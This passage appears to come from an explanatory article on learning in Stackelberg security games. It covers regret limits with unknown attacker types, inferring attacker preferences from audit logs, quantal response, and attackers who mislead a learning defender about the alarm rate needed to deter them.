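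*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for attackers who arrive at random from a fixed population, a more realistic assumption than an adversary that halves the range every round. If the defender knows nothing about the types' payoffs and sees only their actions, no method can guarantee that average regret will vanish. If the defender also learns each attacker's type afterwards, regret can be limited to roughly √T over T rounds. For a network defender, that would mean working out who was behind each attack and what they wanted, which is often the hardest part of an investigation.

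### Reading preferences from the evidence

A defender can infer what attackers care about from their actions on a compromised computer as well as from their choice of target. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with audit logs. Their program links related events in the log and matches them to known techniques, such as gaining higher privileges or deleting evidence. It then looks for the preferences that would best explain the sequence, expressed as weights on six features, including impact, evasion and length of stay.

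Nobody knows the attackers' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi check whether two different inference methods agree. Agreement is weak support, because both methods could share a mistaken assumption, such as that the attacker chose well. The logs also come only from people who attacked, so they don't show what would have kept those people away, which a defender must know to set an alarm rate that deters attacks.

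A defender can learn more about an attacker's payoffs if the attacker makes mistakes. A perfect attacker's choice shows which target is best for them but not by how much. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* assumes quantal response, in which the attacker chooses targets with higher expected payoffs more often. If such an attacker chooses one target three times as often as another, the difference in expected payoff is log 3, or about 1.1, divided by the precision λ. The defender needs a separate estimate of λ to calculate the difference.

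### Attackers who know the defender is learning

All these methods assume that an attacker's behaviour honestly reveals what the attacker wants. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) calls this assumption overoptimistic. In the alarm game, an honest attacker gains about 2.6 during the five-round search and nothing afterwards. A cunning attacker waits in all five rounds, so the defender halves the alarm rate each round, from 50% down to 3.1%, concludes that almost any rate is enough, and settles on 3.1%. The cunning attacker's next attack then has an expected gain of 4.8, more than the honest attacker gains in total.

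A defender who resumed the search would soon raise the rate again, but the attacker could repeat the trick. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning methods that tolerate some misleading responses. In the alarm game, the defender can also refuse to test very low rates. If the defender is sure that a breach is worth at least 4 to any attacker, no rate below 80% could deter an attack, so a lack of attacks at 50% is a reason to suspect deception.
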